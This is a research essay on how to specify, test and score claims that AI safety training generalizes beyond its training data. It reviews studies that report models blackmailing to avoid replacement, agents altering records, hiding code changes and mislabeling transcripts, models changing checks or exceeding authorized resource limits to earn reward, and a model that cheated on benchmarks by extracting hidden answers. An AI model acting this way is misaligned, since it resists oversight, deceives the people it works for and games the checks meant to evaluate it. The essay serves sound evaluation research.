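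Some choices clearly came before the results. The models in most of the experiments finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they can't have learned about it from that publication. Kutasov and colleagues also list the explanations they considered at the outset and their reasons for expecting certain methods to work. These lists are useful, but they appear in the finished post, and readers have no dated plan to compare them with.

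Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near copies of the honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail. In situations far from its training data, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about the cause. Kutasov and colleagues also note, as a limitation, that a perfect score on the honeypots doesn't establish how a model acts elsewhere. A later set of case studies from Anthropic describes agents in simulated deployments that altered records, hid a code change, mislabeled a transcript and coached a human proxy.

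### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Pretraining, the long first stage in which language models learn from general text, includes a great deal of writing about dangerous AI. Models might learn from it to predict that AIs behave badly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and adding synthetic documents about AIs that face a temptation and act well. They generated thousands of documents for each of 2,671 multiple-choice questions and none for another 1,503 questions drawn from textbook material.

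Before any further training, the share of misaligned answers fell from 45% to 9% on the questions with matching documents and from 40% to 6% on the withheld ones. Tice and colleagues must have fixed this split before they had results, because they needed it to generate the documents. But the shift is modest, because both sets pose the same kind of choice in the same format.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested these documents under larger shifts, using a model similar to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Midtraining comes between pretraining and post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. One run included 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AIs, a second included as many about misbehaving AIs, and a third skipped midtraining. All three models then went through the same post-training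 in mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI left safety training out of post-training to isolate the effect of the documents.

The tests fall into three groups, increasingly different from the documents. On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the model trained on documents showing good behavior did best of the three and the one trained on documents showing misbehavior did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the withheld questions.

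Models trained on either kind of document scored at least as high on seven chat evaluations as the model that skipped midtraining, and the two kinds did about equally well on five. The documents about *misbehaving* AIs gave the better result on a benchmark of concern for human well-being, while those about well-behaved AIs did better on a blackmail test.

The agentic evaluations tested for covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and included impossible coding tasks. The three models' average results on these evaluations did not differ significantly. The model trained on good examples did best on tests of collusion between agents and falsification of logs, and worst on a test of checking long documents. Arguing now that collusion and falsified logs were the tests that mattered would mean choosing the distribution shift based on the results.

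The answer to whether the documents helped depends on the shift and also on the comparator:

| Primary test | Compared with no midtraining | Compared with documents about misbehaving AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Better | Better |
| Seven chat evaluations | Same or better on all | Similar on five, better on one, worse on one |
| Agentic evaluations, averaged | No significant difference | No significant difference |

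The claim succeeds if the primary test is the multiple-choice questions, but fails if it is the agentic average. On the chat evaluations, the first comparison supports the claim that adding these documents improves behavior, but the second gives almost no support to the claim that *good examples* improve behavior. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may help by making the topic of alignment more salient to the model. The study did not include a run with 340 million tokens on an unrelated subject, which would have tested whether the topic matters.

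OpenAI also chose how to group the tests. It put its blackmail test among the chat evaluations, although the test is slightly adapted from a scenario in Anthropic's work on agentic misalignment. Kutasov and colleagues describe that scenario as a test of autonomous tool use. On this test, midtraining on either kind of document did substantially better than no midtraining. Moving the test to the agentic group would have given that group a clear success, though not necessarily a significant average.

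A similar question about distance applies to the chat group. The benchmark that measures concern for human well-being presents hard tradeoffs in 12 domains, with a scoring guide for each prompt, much like the trait conversations that Jagadeesh and colleagues used for training. It would probably be a close test for their trait-trained model, though it is a distant one for a model trained on fictional documents.

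Much of this study's design was public before the results, because OpenAI took the documents, the multiple-choice questions and the idea of training on both good and bad examples from Tice and colleagues. Readers can therefore check that OpenAI did not tailor them to its findings. OpenAI does not state in its post when it chose the chat and agentic evaluations, or how it selected what it calls "a representative subset" of one suite of scheming tests. It describes the experiments as preliminary, with early negative results. Each condition was run only once, so the results can't show how much of the difference between conditions is luck.

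### Why the two document studies can both be right

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents. They report that training on a large set of documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This seems at first to contradict OpenAI's conclusion that alignment midtraining did not meaningfully improve its model.

The amount of text is unlikely to explain the difference, because OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and one of Anthropic's sets, which cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, had over 300 million. The documents differed more in content. OpenAI's describe fictional scenarios in which AIs choose the aligned option over a misaligned one. Anthropic's include imitation blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts about how one particular model should think and behave, along with stories that show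 a character's reasons and state of mind.

The later training differed too. Anthropic then fine-tuned its models on chat transcripts and, in a separate experiment, used reinforcement learning in environments that target harmlessness. The benefit of the documents lasted throughout the reinforcement learning. OpenAI then trained its models on mathematics and coding, with no safety training. The Anthropic study shows that a benefit can survive training that rewards harmless behavior, while the OpenAI study shows that a different benefit did not extend to agentic tests after training that did not target it.

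Documents might work mainly by shaping what a model learns from later safety training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of how the model should behave, then fine-tuned them for alignment. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the specification in the documents, and the method substantially reduced agentic misalignment. If this is how the documents work, OpenAI's pipeline left out the stage where they would have helped. Tice and colleagues did include safety examples in their post-training, and the documents still made a large difference. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the misalignment rate was 9% with the good documents and 34% without them. However, they measured that gap on the questions with matching documents, so it is weak evidence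 about agents.

The studies' results don't conflict on blackmail, the one scenario they share. Blackmail is Anthropic's main measure for its documents, and it is also one of the tests on which OpenAI's midtrained models clearly beat the baseline. Finding out whether the content or the later training matters more would require putting both sets of documents through both pipelines and running the same tests on all the resulting models.

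### The studies in the claim template

The table fills in the claim template for each study. The last row lists what the researchers say or show they had decided before seeing results.

| Blank | Jagadeesh and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI, midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, the training | Reinforcement learning with 5% trait data | Fine-tuning on near-test scenarios (30–85 million tokens) or advice (3 million) | Midtraining on 230,000 documents, then reasoning post-training |
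| D, the training distribution | Conversations on 15 traits in 12 domains; only health in one arm | Temptations like those in the honeypots, or users' ethical dilemmas | Documents about AIs that choose the aligned action |
| B, the behavior | Deception, reward hacking, harmful advice and others | Blackmail, research sabotage and framing; wider misbehavior in the assessment | Misaligned answers, chat responses and agent actions |
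| C, the comparator | Same starting model and computing power, standard data only | Claude Sonnet 4 without the added training | No midtraining, or documents about misbehaving AIs |
| S, the shifts | 53 evaluations; 19 non-health evaluations for the health-only arm | Three honeypots; automated assessment | Multiple-choice questions; seven chat evaluations; agentic evaluations |
| M, the metric | Evaluations improved and mean change in score | Average misalignment rate; assessment scores | Alignment score on each evaluation and on average |
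| δ, the threshold | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Settled before results | Timing of the choice of evaluations not stated | Models pretrained before the blackmail scenario was public; timing of other choices not stated | Documents and multiple-choice questions already public; timing of other choices not stated |

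## Deciding which shifts count as held out

The table above can only list evaluations for S. Readers can see from such a list which tests the researchers ran, but not which other situations their claims cover. To specify S in advance, a team has to describe what changes between training and test, what stays the same, which situations count, and which data must stay out of training. It also needs evidence that the situations are new to the model.

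### Naming what changes

An axis is one way the test situations differ from the training distribution. In the examples below, the model's safety training consisted of short English chats.

| Axis | Training distribution | Possible held-out shift |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Requests about weapons and drugs | Requests about financial fraud |
| Format | One question, one answer | A task that takes the model 50 steps |
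| Tools | None | A tool that can make payments |
| Length | A few hundred words | A case file of 100,000 words |
| Language | English | Swahili |
| Stakes | A mistake wastes a user's time | A mistake deletes a company's records |
| Type of failure | Helping with a harmful request | Hiding an error from the user |

Li and colleagues describe their shift with unusual precision. They fine-tuned models on single-turn conversations, then tested them as a company's email agent that is about to be replaced and could prevent this by doing harm. They name three differences between training and testing: the test involves tools and long contexts, the model comes across the opportunity to misbehave instead of reading about it in a question, and behaving well means accepting being replaced.

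The type of failure was not new, however, because the specification behind their training data explains how fear of termination can undermine good judgment. Midtraining and fine-tuning together cut the misalignment rate of Qwen2.5-32B from 68% to 5%. This is good evidence that lessons about self-preservation carry over from conversation to action, but much weaker evidence about failures that the specification doesn't discuss.

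A test can change several axes at once, for example by adding tools and lengthening documents. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, call this a compositional shift. If a model fails such a test, the team can't tell which change was responsible. But testing the changes separately can miss failures, because a model that handles tools and long documents separately may still fail when it has to use tools on a long document. A team that wants to both identify causes and catch these combined failures can run four conditions: neither change, tools only, length only, and both. If it can run only one, it should probably test the combination that users will encounter and claim generalization only to that combination.

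### Stating what stays the same

Listing what stays constant helps readers notice a second change that the team didn't intend, such as the changed phrasing in Gupta and colleagues' tool requests. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied how models perform for users unlike those whose prompts they were trained on. Within each comparison, they kept the base model, the amount of training data, the training procedure and the scoring method fixed, and varied only whose prompts went into the training set.

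For safety training, the list should also state whether the right response stays the same under each shift. Suppose a model has learned to refuse transfers above $1,000. If the requests come in Swahili, it should still refuse the same transfers. If the user's limit rises to $5,000, the inputs look almost the same, but the model should no longer refuse a $3,000 transfer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet still fail under different goals or a different form of interaction.

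### An inclusion rule that a stranger could apply

"Agentic settings" is too vague to serve as a rule, because two careful readers could disagree about whether a given test belongs. Seegmiller and Preum wrote much better rules, using metadata to split the English prompts in WildChat, a public collection of about a million requests to OpenAI's models. For shifts over time, they sorted the prompts by timestamp into 12 blocks and tested models on blocks later than any in their training data. For shifts between users, they grouped people by when they first appeared in the data and how many prompts they sent per day. For shifts between places, they used nine regions with enough data. Anyone with the dataset could rebuild the resulting 192 pairs of training and test data.

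On average, models trained on prompts unlike those in the test lost 73% of comparisons with models trained on prompts like them. The study measured how well models follow instructions, with another language model as the judge, so it isn't direct evidence about safety. But it does show that a boundary drawn from metadata, without looking at how any model performs, can identify shifts that affect performance. A clear rule can still have a misleading name. For example, users in Tokyo and California may differ in what they ask about as well as in where they live.

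For a claim about payments, a team might use this rule: *include an environment if at least one available tool can move money or commit someone to paying it.* The rule clearly covers refunds and hotel bookings, which people could argue about under the looser label "payment tools". Before running any model in the candidate environments, the team can check the wording by asking two outsiders to sort 50 of them and looking at where they disagree. The rule should use only features visible beforehand, because a criterion like "environments in which the model understands the task" would let the team decide which environments count after seeing the model's behavior.

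### Keeping the shift out of the training data

Keeping a shift held out is hard because a modern language model is trained in several stages. Wang and colleagues therefore define "out of distribution" relative to a named stage. For example, a coding instruction in an unusual format may be familiar from pretraining but unlike anything in the later instruction data. Wang and colleagues also distinguish between stages whose data researchers can sample and stages they can observe only partly or not at all.

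Exact copies are the easiest data to exclude. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) removed every training example whose prompt also appeared in their validation or test data, which was fewer than 300 of 10,931 examples. Exact matching doesn't catch paraphrases, and it is nearly useless for synthetic data. A template with blanks for the company, the executive and the secret can produce thousands of blackmail scenarios without repeating one. If some of them go into training and others into the test, the shift is no longer held out, even though no two prompts match.

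The exclusion list should therefore name the templates and instructions used to produce the test, and rule out any training data made from them. It should also rule out data generated by a language model that was given test items as examples. The same exclusions have to apply to the comparator.

Pretraining is the hardest stage to check. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tried two ways to detect whether their models had seen the test sets in pretraining, but the results were inconclusive in most cases. Even for OLMo2, whose training data are public, they found a direct search harder than expected. For most models, a team can say only that a shift was held out from safety training and instruction tuning, and that exposure in pretraining is unknown.

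A comparator built from the same pretrained model removes part of this problem. Both models have seen the same pretraining text, so that text alone can't explain why the safety-trained model does better. But the safety training may have worked because a few examples were enough to bring out behavior the model had already learned from the web. In that case, the result might not hold for safety training on a model without that pretraining.

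### Leaving out a whole task

The most convincing way to show that a shift is new is to leave an entire task or domain out of training. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) does this with simulated workflows in which breaking a stated rule earns more reward than any way of following it. Shen trained one version of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the task reward alone and another on the same reward minus a penalty for any violation.

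Both versions trained only on a task called Validation, in which the model repairs software and publishes evidence that it works. The model can cheat there by changing the checks or reusing an outdated report. Shen then tested both versions on Allocation, a task with different work, different available operations and a different way to cheat. In Allocation, the model distributes resources over several periods and can cheat by exceeding its authorized total.

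On Validation, the task-trained model broke the rules in all 48 attempts and the safety-trained model in none. On a frozen panel of 32 new Allocation instances, the task-trained model committed profitable violations (those that earn more than any permitted strategy could) in 28 of 62 attempts (45.2%), and the safety-trained model in 17 of 62 (27.4%). The total is 62 because one task had missing records. Shen had fixed both models before testing them on Allocation. An earlier panel of 24 instances gave a similar gap, with violations in 20 of 48 attempts for the task-trained model and 12 of 48 for the safety-trained model.

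Part of the penalty's effect carried over to a task that neither model had trained on. But the original model, before either kind of training, committed 20 profitable violations out of 62, compared with 17 for the safety-trained model. Counting unprofitable violations too, each committed 39. The penalty seems mainly to have prevented the harm that training on task reward would otherwise have done. There was only one trained model of each kind, so a second run could give a different gap.

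A held-out task can still share features with the training tasks. Shen's workflows are all built the same way, with instructions that state the rule, an advantage to cheating, and a setting and tools written by a language model. A model could learn something about this structure that wouldn't help it in a real company, where nobody has written the rule down. The 32 new instances are also less varied than one might expect from their number, because they combine new job values with fixed templates for costs and capacities. The same problem applies to the health-only and health-excluded models in the OpenAI study.

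Results can also depend heavily on which task a team leaves out. In another experiment, Shen trained models on Allocation and a second resource task, then tested them on workflows for releasing a product. When the evidence requirements changed partway through, the safety-trained model completed 89.1% of attempts safely, against 53.1% for the task-trained one. When the workflow combined changing evidence with limits on resources, the rates were 56.3% and 45.3%. Training had covered neither workflow. The gain was 36 points in the first and 11 in the second, even though the second included resource limits, which resembled the training tasks.

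A more thorough design would leave out each task in turn. With eight tasks, that takes eight training runs per method, which is affordable for a 4-billion-parameter model but perhaps not for a frontier one.

### Telling training prompts from test prompts with a classifier

If two sets of prompts come from the same distribution, no classifier should be able to tell them apart better than chance. Kumar and colleagues used this idea to support their claim that a new way of ordering safety training data, from easy to hard, improves behavior out of distribution. They took their training data from two public collections of safe and unsafe responses and tested the models on three benchmarks of harmful requests: AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI.

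They turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the prompt came from the training data or a benchmark. They scored it on prompts it hadn't been fitted to, using the AUC, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a random benchmark prompt above a random training prompt. An AUC of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. The AUC was 0.998 for AdvBench, 0.978 for SorryBench and 0.964 for HEx-PHI. When they split the training data in half and tried to tell the halves apart, it was 0.503. A second embedding model gave nearly the same results.

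The training and benchmark prompts clearly come from different distributions, but this doesn't show that the benchmarks require anything new of the model. The AdvBench requests that Kumar and colleagues print are commands to write malware or plan a theft, while the training prompts they print are questions. A classifier could use that difference to tell the two sets apart, but a model should refuse a harmful request whether it is phrased as a command or a question. If a team made a test set by capitalizing every letter of its training prompts, a case-sensitive classifier would separate the two sets perfectly, even though the requests were the same.

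Kumar and colleagues also compared topics, which is more informative because it specifies an axis of shift. All 11 of their harm categories occur in both the training data and the benchmarks, so no topic is entirely new. But the categories that each make up less than 5% of the training data together account for 14% of training prompts and 39% of test prompts. In these categories, the new method cut harmful responses from 29.7% to 7.5%, compared with a drop from 16.5% to 4.4% in the others. Kumar and colleagues emphasize the larger absolute drop in the rare categories, but both rates fell by about three quarters. The data support the claim that the method works about as well on rare topics as on common ones, which is useful but narrower than a claim that it works "out of distribution".

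The AUC is also a poor measure of distance. AdvBench was the easiest benchmark to tell apart from the training data, but after standard training the Llama and Yi models gave fewer harmful responses on it than on the other two benchmarks. Only the Qwen model gave more harmful responses on AdvBench than on the others.

A classifier can also miss an important change. Shen created pairs of tasks that were identical except for how many external requests the model was allowed to make. In one pair, the safety-trained model stayed within both limits, making 9 requests under the tight one and 17 under the loose one. Seventeen requests would have violated the tight limit, but an embedding of the instructions might hardly differ between the two tasks.

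Research on image models gives another reason for caution. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that accuracy on shifted images was strongly correlated with accuracy on the original images across many models and datasets. For those shifts, the ordinary test would have predicted much of the result on the shifted images. The correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions and for one set of tissue images. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) compared 172 pairs of datasets and found that the relationship depended largely on the dataset.

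A classifier is most useful as a warning. If a team says its test prompts are very different in wording or topic, but the classifier's AUC is close to 0.5, something is wrong with the description or the data.

### Ranking distance with judges

A team can also ask people, or language models, to rank the shifts by how far they are from the training data. The judges would see a description of the training data, some samples from it and a description of each shift, but no results. With ten shifts, each judge could compare all 45 pairs and say which shift is further away on a named axis. Before asking, the team would record who the judges are, what they will compare and how it will combine their answers, so that nobody can relabel a shift as "too far" after a failure. If the judges often disagree, the team could sort the shifts into "near", "middle" and "far" instead of ranking all ten.

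Judges may confuse how new a situation is with how difficult it is, and automatic measures can have the same problem. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Niu and Yin, 2026) reports that a language model's internal activity becomes concentrated in fewer dimensions when the input is further from its training data, but also when the task is harder. A mathematics problem could therefore look far from the training data just because it is hard. Judges can at least rate novelty and difficulty separately.

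Even judges who agree perfectly may be wrong about which changes affect the model's behavior. Shen took one workflow with changing evidence requirements and rewrote it for four settings, keeping the computations and rules the same. The safety-trained model completed more attempts safely than the task-trained one in all four, but its lead was 50 percentage points in financial settlement and only 12.5 in public services. A panel of judges would probably have called these four shifts about equally far from the training tasks. The judges' ranking is still worth recording, as long as readers treat it as an informed opinion about distance rather than a measurement.

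### Does "out of distribution" mean anything for language models?

Some researchers doubt that language models have a clear boundary between what is in and out of distribution. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary as blurry because the training data are so broad. Wenzel and colleagues call out-of-distribution generalization "a generally ill-posed problem". If a model was trained on a large part of the web, its developer can seldom show that a situation was absent from the training data, and most developers don't publish their pretraining data.

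There is also no agreed measure of distance. It isn't obvious whether a payment request in English is further from a set of English chats than a plain question in Swahili is. Using the probability that the model assigns to a text would make "out of distribution" mean only "unfamiliar to this model", and nobody could say beforehand which situations count.

*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids these problems by creating a shift that is known to be held out. The researchers used TinyStories, a set of simple stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain practically no typos, so misspelled words are new to a small model trained only on these stories. The researchers could also control the size of the shift by changing the share of words with a typo, but nobody can set up a frontier model this way.

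The best reply to the objection is that a claim can name the axis along which training and test differ without measuring the total distance between them. Doctors who test a drug on people over 75, after earlier trials enrolled only younger adults, need to know the patients' ages but not how far apart the two groups are overall. Similarly, "training on chats without tools reduced forbidden payments" has a clear meaning whether or not payments are out of distribution in an absolute sense.

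Rough measures of distance can be useful within a single axis. Seegmiller and Preum compared sets of prompts with MAUVE, an embedding-based score that gets closer to 0 as two sets differ more. The score averaged 0.54 for prompts from different times and 0.05 for prompts from different places. For shifts across time, larger measured shifts tended to come with larger losses in performance.

A developer who accepts this reply can still defend specific claims, but can no longer say that safety training "generalizes out of distribution" without naming the axis, or that one study's shift was larger than another's along a different axis. That seems a small loss, since the general claim was never testable.

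### A fixed list or a random draw

Suppose a developer picks ten tools by hand, and the safety-trained model reaches the passing threshold with each one. This supports a claim about those ten tools. It may also be evidence about other tools, but there is no way to calculate how strong that evidence is.

A model that handles one shift well may handle another badly. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. OPT-30B scored 86.0% on one and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. They also found that models that did better than expected on one dataset, given their performance on the original dataset, sometimes did better than expected on another and sometimes worse. For the same two datasets, the relationship could be positive for one model and negative for another. The study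 covers a single task and models of at most 32 billion parameters, so it may exaggerate the problem for current systems.

A random draw allows a stronger conclusion. The developer first defines a shift family, a population of shifts from which it will choose the ones to test, such as all the tools in a public registry on a given date. It then draws some at random. If a share *p* of a large family would pass, the chance that *n* random draws all pass is *pⁿ*. The 95% lower bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is exactly 5%:

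p = 0.05^(1/n).

For ten draws this is about 0.74, because if fewer than 74% of the tools would pass, all ten drawn would pass less than 5% of the time.

| Random draws, all passing | 95% lower bound on the passing share of the family |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

At 95% confidence, ten passes out of ten are compatible with failure on a quarter of the family. Raising the lower bound on the pass rate to 95% takes 59 passes out of 59. With nine passes out of ten, the bound drops to 61%, and a developer that wants a 95% bound despite one failure needs 93 draws. The same number of draws gives a stronger bound for a small family. If the registry has only 20 tools and ten random ones pass, then at least 17 of the 20 would pass, at the same level of confidence.

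*OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, applies similar reasoning to models instead of shifts. From a sample of open models, it infers with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such models have training data that overlap its training-image set by no more than 5%. This kind of inference depends on how the sample was selected. Researchers can measure overlap only for models whose training data they can inspect, and these may not be typical.

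The bound on the family holds even if the shifts are related to each other, because the tested shifts are drawn at random. But it applies only to the models tested, and models from a second training run might pass on a different share. A tool can also pass by luck. If training has no effect on some tools and 5% of those pass anyway, the bound on the share with a real effect falls from 74% to 73%.

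The choice of family matters much more. Suppose a registry contains 90 tools that can only read information and 10 that can move money, and the safety-trained model passes with every read-only tool but fails with every tool that can move money. About a third of the time, a random draw of ten tools will include only read-only ones, and the developer will report ten passes out of ten. To prevent this, the developer can draw separately from each group, or name a few high-stakes tools that must pass in addition to the random ones. Results for the random tools provide some evidence about the rest, but results for the named tools apply only to those tools.

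Some deployments have no family of shifts to draw from. Wang and colleagues call a deployment open-ended if nobody can list or limit the possible shifts when designing the system. If customers connect their own tools, a developer could draw at random from the tools customers connected last month, but the bound would hold only for those tools.

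## Fixing the behavior measured, the comparison and the threshold

The calculation above treats each tool as a pass or a fail. To tell which it is, a team first has to decide how to score the model's behavior, what to compare the score with and how good the result must be to pass.

### From a word to a score

Suppose a developer claims that training made an agent less deceptive. In one test run, the agent books a flight for the wrong day, notices the mistake and tells the user only that the booking is complete. That statement is true, so the run counts as deception only if the scoring rule covers leaving out what the user needs to know as well as making false statements. A developer who chooses the rule after reading the transcripts could change the measured rate considerably.

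Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate the criterion that researchers care about from the grader that applies it, which is often another language model. They find that researchers studying harmful requests seldom write the criterion down. Without a written criterion, nobody can say how accurate the grader is, because accuracy means agreement with the criterion. A precise criterion can still be useless, as in their example of counting a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". The test items matter too. They checked ten requests from a published test set, all of which supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, and found that complying would have clearly broken the rules in only one case.

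For a test of deception, the plan could contain entries like these.

| What to fix | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Scoring rule | The agent says something false about its own actions, or hides an error that the user needs to know about |
| Grader | A named model and version, with its full prompt |
| Grader's settings | Temperature 0 (no deliberate randomness), one verdict per transcript |
| Agent's settings | Temperature 1, at most 50 steps |
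| Attempts | One run per request |
| Refusals | Not deceptive, but reported separately |
| No real attempt at the task | Not deceptive, but a failure in the capability check |
| Crashes | Rerun once, then drop the request for both models |

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports most of these details for a study of agents with simulated tools. The grader scored safety from 0 to 3, and Plaut notes that the grader's prompt essentially defines safety. A run ended when the agent gave a final answer, reached 8,000 tokens or failed to act after five reminders. If a grader gave no valid verdict at temperature 0, Plaut reran it at 0.3.

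The number of attempts can matter more than anything else in the table. A model with a 1% chance of complying with a harmful request on each attempt has a 98% chance of complying at least once in 392 attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the sampling settings of two Llama 2 models, the failure rate for single attempts stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one failure in 49 attempts rose with temperature.

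How researchers count questionable runs can also decide the result. METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, estimated the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with those runs discarded and over 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. But it already had a standard rule of counting cheating as failure, so readers can tell that 11 hours is the main estimate. METR was testing capability, but a safety team has to make the same choice about runs it considers invalid.

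### Graders that also shaped the training

A model trained on a grader's scores can learn the grader's mistakes along with the intended behavior. Suppose a grader tends to give high marks for honesty to responses containing the phrase "to be fully transparent". Training will make the phrase more common. If the same grader then scores the test, the model will seem more honest with every new tool and in every new domain, because the phrase fits in any response. This could be mistaken for unusually broad generalization.

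Plaut guarded against this by using two graders, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini. Plaut trained models on preferences from one grader's scores and tested them with the other, to check that they had learned more than "the quirks of a particular evaluator". On the same runs, Qwen scored GPT-4.1 as safer than the smaller GPT-4.1 nano (1.77 to 1.67), while GPT-5 mini scored it as less safe (1.34 to 1.72).

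Swapping graders doesn't remove mistakes that both graders make, and Plaut's two graders used the same prompt and the same list of risks for each task. Swapping them also doesn't create a distribution shift, since the training and test tasks came from one set of 144.

Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, measured how much reusing a single judge can inflate a result. They had language models write tests for catching faulty programs, and selected the best tests by treating the output of one accepted program as correct. On held-out tasks, a method that mutated the tests beat a single attempt by 11.6 points with one model and 12.6 with another. Liang and colleagues then checked the selected tests against other accepted programs, and when they removed every test on which the programs disagreed, the lead fell to 2.1 and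 2.2 points. The study involved selecting tests rather than training a model, but safety training against a single grader could inflate results in the same way. Jagadeesh and colleagues state that their evaluations use different graders from the training, which makes this explanation less likely for their result.

### Graders that err more on one model

A grader that never took part in training can still favor one of the two models. Let *f* be the true failure rate, *a* the share of real failures that the grader catches, and *b* the share of acceptable runs that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

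m = a·f + b·(1 − f).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the grader is right on 80% of each system's outputs. The grader catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable outputs, so the measured failure rate is 46%. For the second system, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. A developer could therefore report a 14-point improvement even though the true failure rate was the same.

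If people label a sample of the outputs, the team can estimate *a* and *b* and solve for the true rate:

f = (m − b) / (a − b).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops this correction and a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in *a* and *b*. But the correction can mislead if the team estimates *a* and *b* once and applies them to both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with two models that answered biology questions. With one grader, *a* − *b* was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In one comparison that used the same *a* and *b* for both models, the corrected estimate favored the less accurate model with high confidence.

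Fiedler studied correct answers rather than safe behavior. Still, safety training often changes how a model writes, so a grader may well treat the trained model and the model it is compared with differently. People should therefore label samples of both models' outputs from the shifted test without knowing which model wrote them.

High overall agreement with human labels isn't enough to show that a grader detects unsafe runs. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska et al., 2025) reports 98.4% agreement between its grader and human experts on safety, but in a test where 2% of runs are unsafe, a grader that approves every run would reach 98%.

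### Four measures that can disagree

Even with perfect scoring, "generalizes" can refer to several quantities. As in the claim template, T is the safety-trained model, C is the comparator, and r(X, S) is the failure rate of model X on the shift S. Similarly, r(X, D) is the failure rate of model X on new examples from the training distribution D.

| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the shift | r(T, S) | How often does the model fail here? |
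| Reduction | r(C, S) − r(T, S) | How much did the training help here? |
| Generalization gap | r(T, S) − r(T, D) | How much worse is the model here than near its training data? |
| Surviving share | [r(C, S) − r(T, S)] / [r(C, D) − r(T, D)] | How much of the gain carried over? |

The generalization gap is usually defined as the in-distribution score minus the shifted score. If the score is the share of safe runs, this definition matches the formula in the table.

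Suppose four developers each train a different model on chats and then test it with tools. Each arrow points from the comparator's failure rate to the trained model's, and the best value for each measure is in bold.

| Model | Chat | Tools | Failure rate on the shift | Reduction | Gap | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% → 2% | 6% → 4% | **4%** | 2 points | 2 points | 25% |
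| 2 | 80% → 5% | 70% → 30% | 30% | **40 points** | 25 points | 53% |
| 3 | 40% → 20% | 25% → 20% | 20% | 5 points | **0 points** | 25% |
| 4 | 20% → 10% | 30% → 21% | 21% | 9 points | 11 points | **90%** |

Every developer can claim the best generalization by a different measure. Model 1 is the safest to connect to tools, but mainly because it was already fairly safe before the training. Model 2's training had by far the largest effect, but the model still fails in 30% of runs. Model 3 has no gap because it fails as often in chat as with tools. Model 4 kept nearly all of a modest gain.

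The reduction is the natural main measure for a claim about what safety training does, but the failure rate on the shift should be reported beside it for anyone deciding whether to deploy the model. The generalization gap is the least suitable of the four measures because, like the earlier comparisons of chat with tool use, it leaves out the comparator. Model 2, for example, has the largest gap even though its training helped the most.

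The gap also depends on how hard the two tests are. Janiak and colleagues used the gap to compare methods for aligning LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, and scored each model by the share of its responses that the grader rated at least as good as a reference answer. One of their unfamiliar safety datasets has especially detailed reference answers, so a model could score lower there without behaving any worse. The reduction is less affected by this problem because a comparator would be scored against the same reference answers.

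Plaut used a version of the surviving share to measure how much of the effect of safety training remains after further training for helpfulness. On average, 84% remained, with estimates for individual models and settings between 64% and 105%. Plaut measured persistence through later training rather than across a distribution shift, but the arithmetic is the same, and so Plaut's warning that the ratio becomes unstable when the initial gain, its denominator, is small applies here too. If training cut chat failures by 2 points, give or take 2, the true gain could be 4 points or close to zero, and the surviving share could be almost anything. A plan that uses this measure should state the smallest in-distribution gain for which the team will calculate it.

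### A comparator that differs only in the safety training

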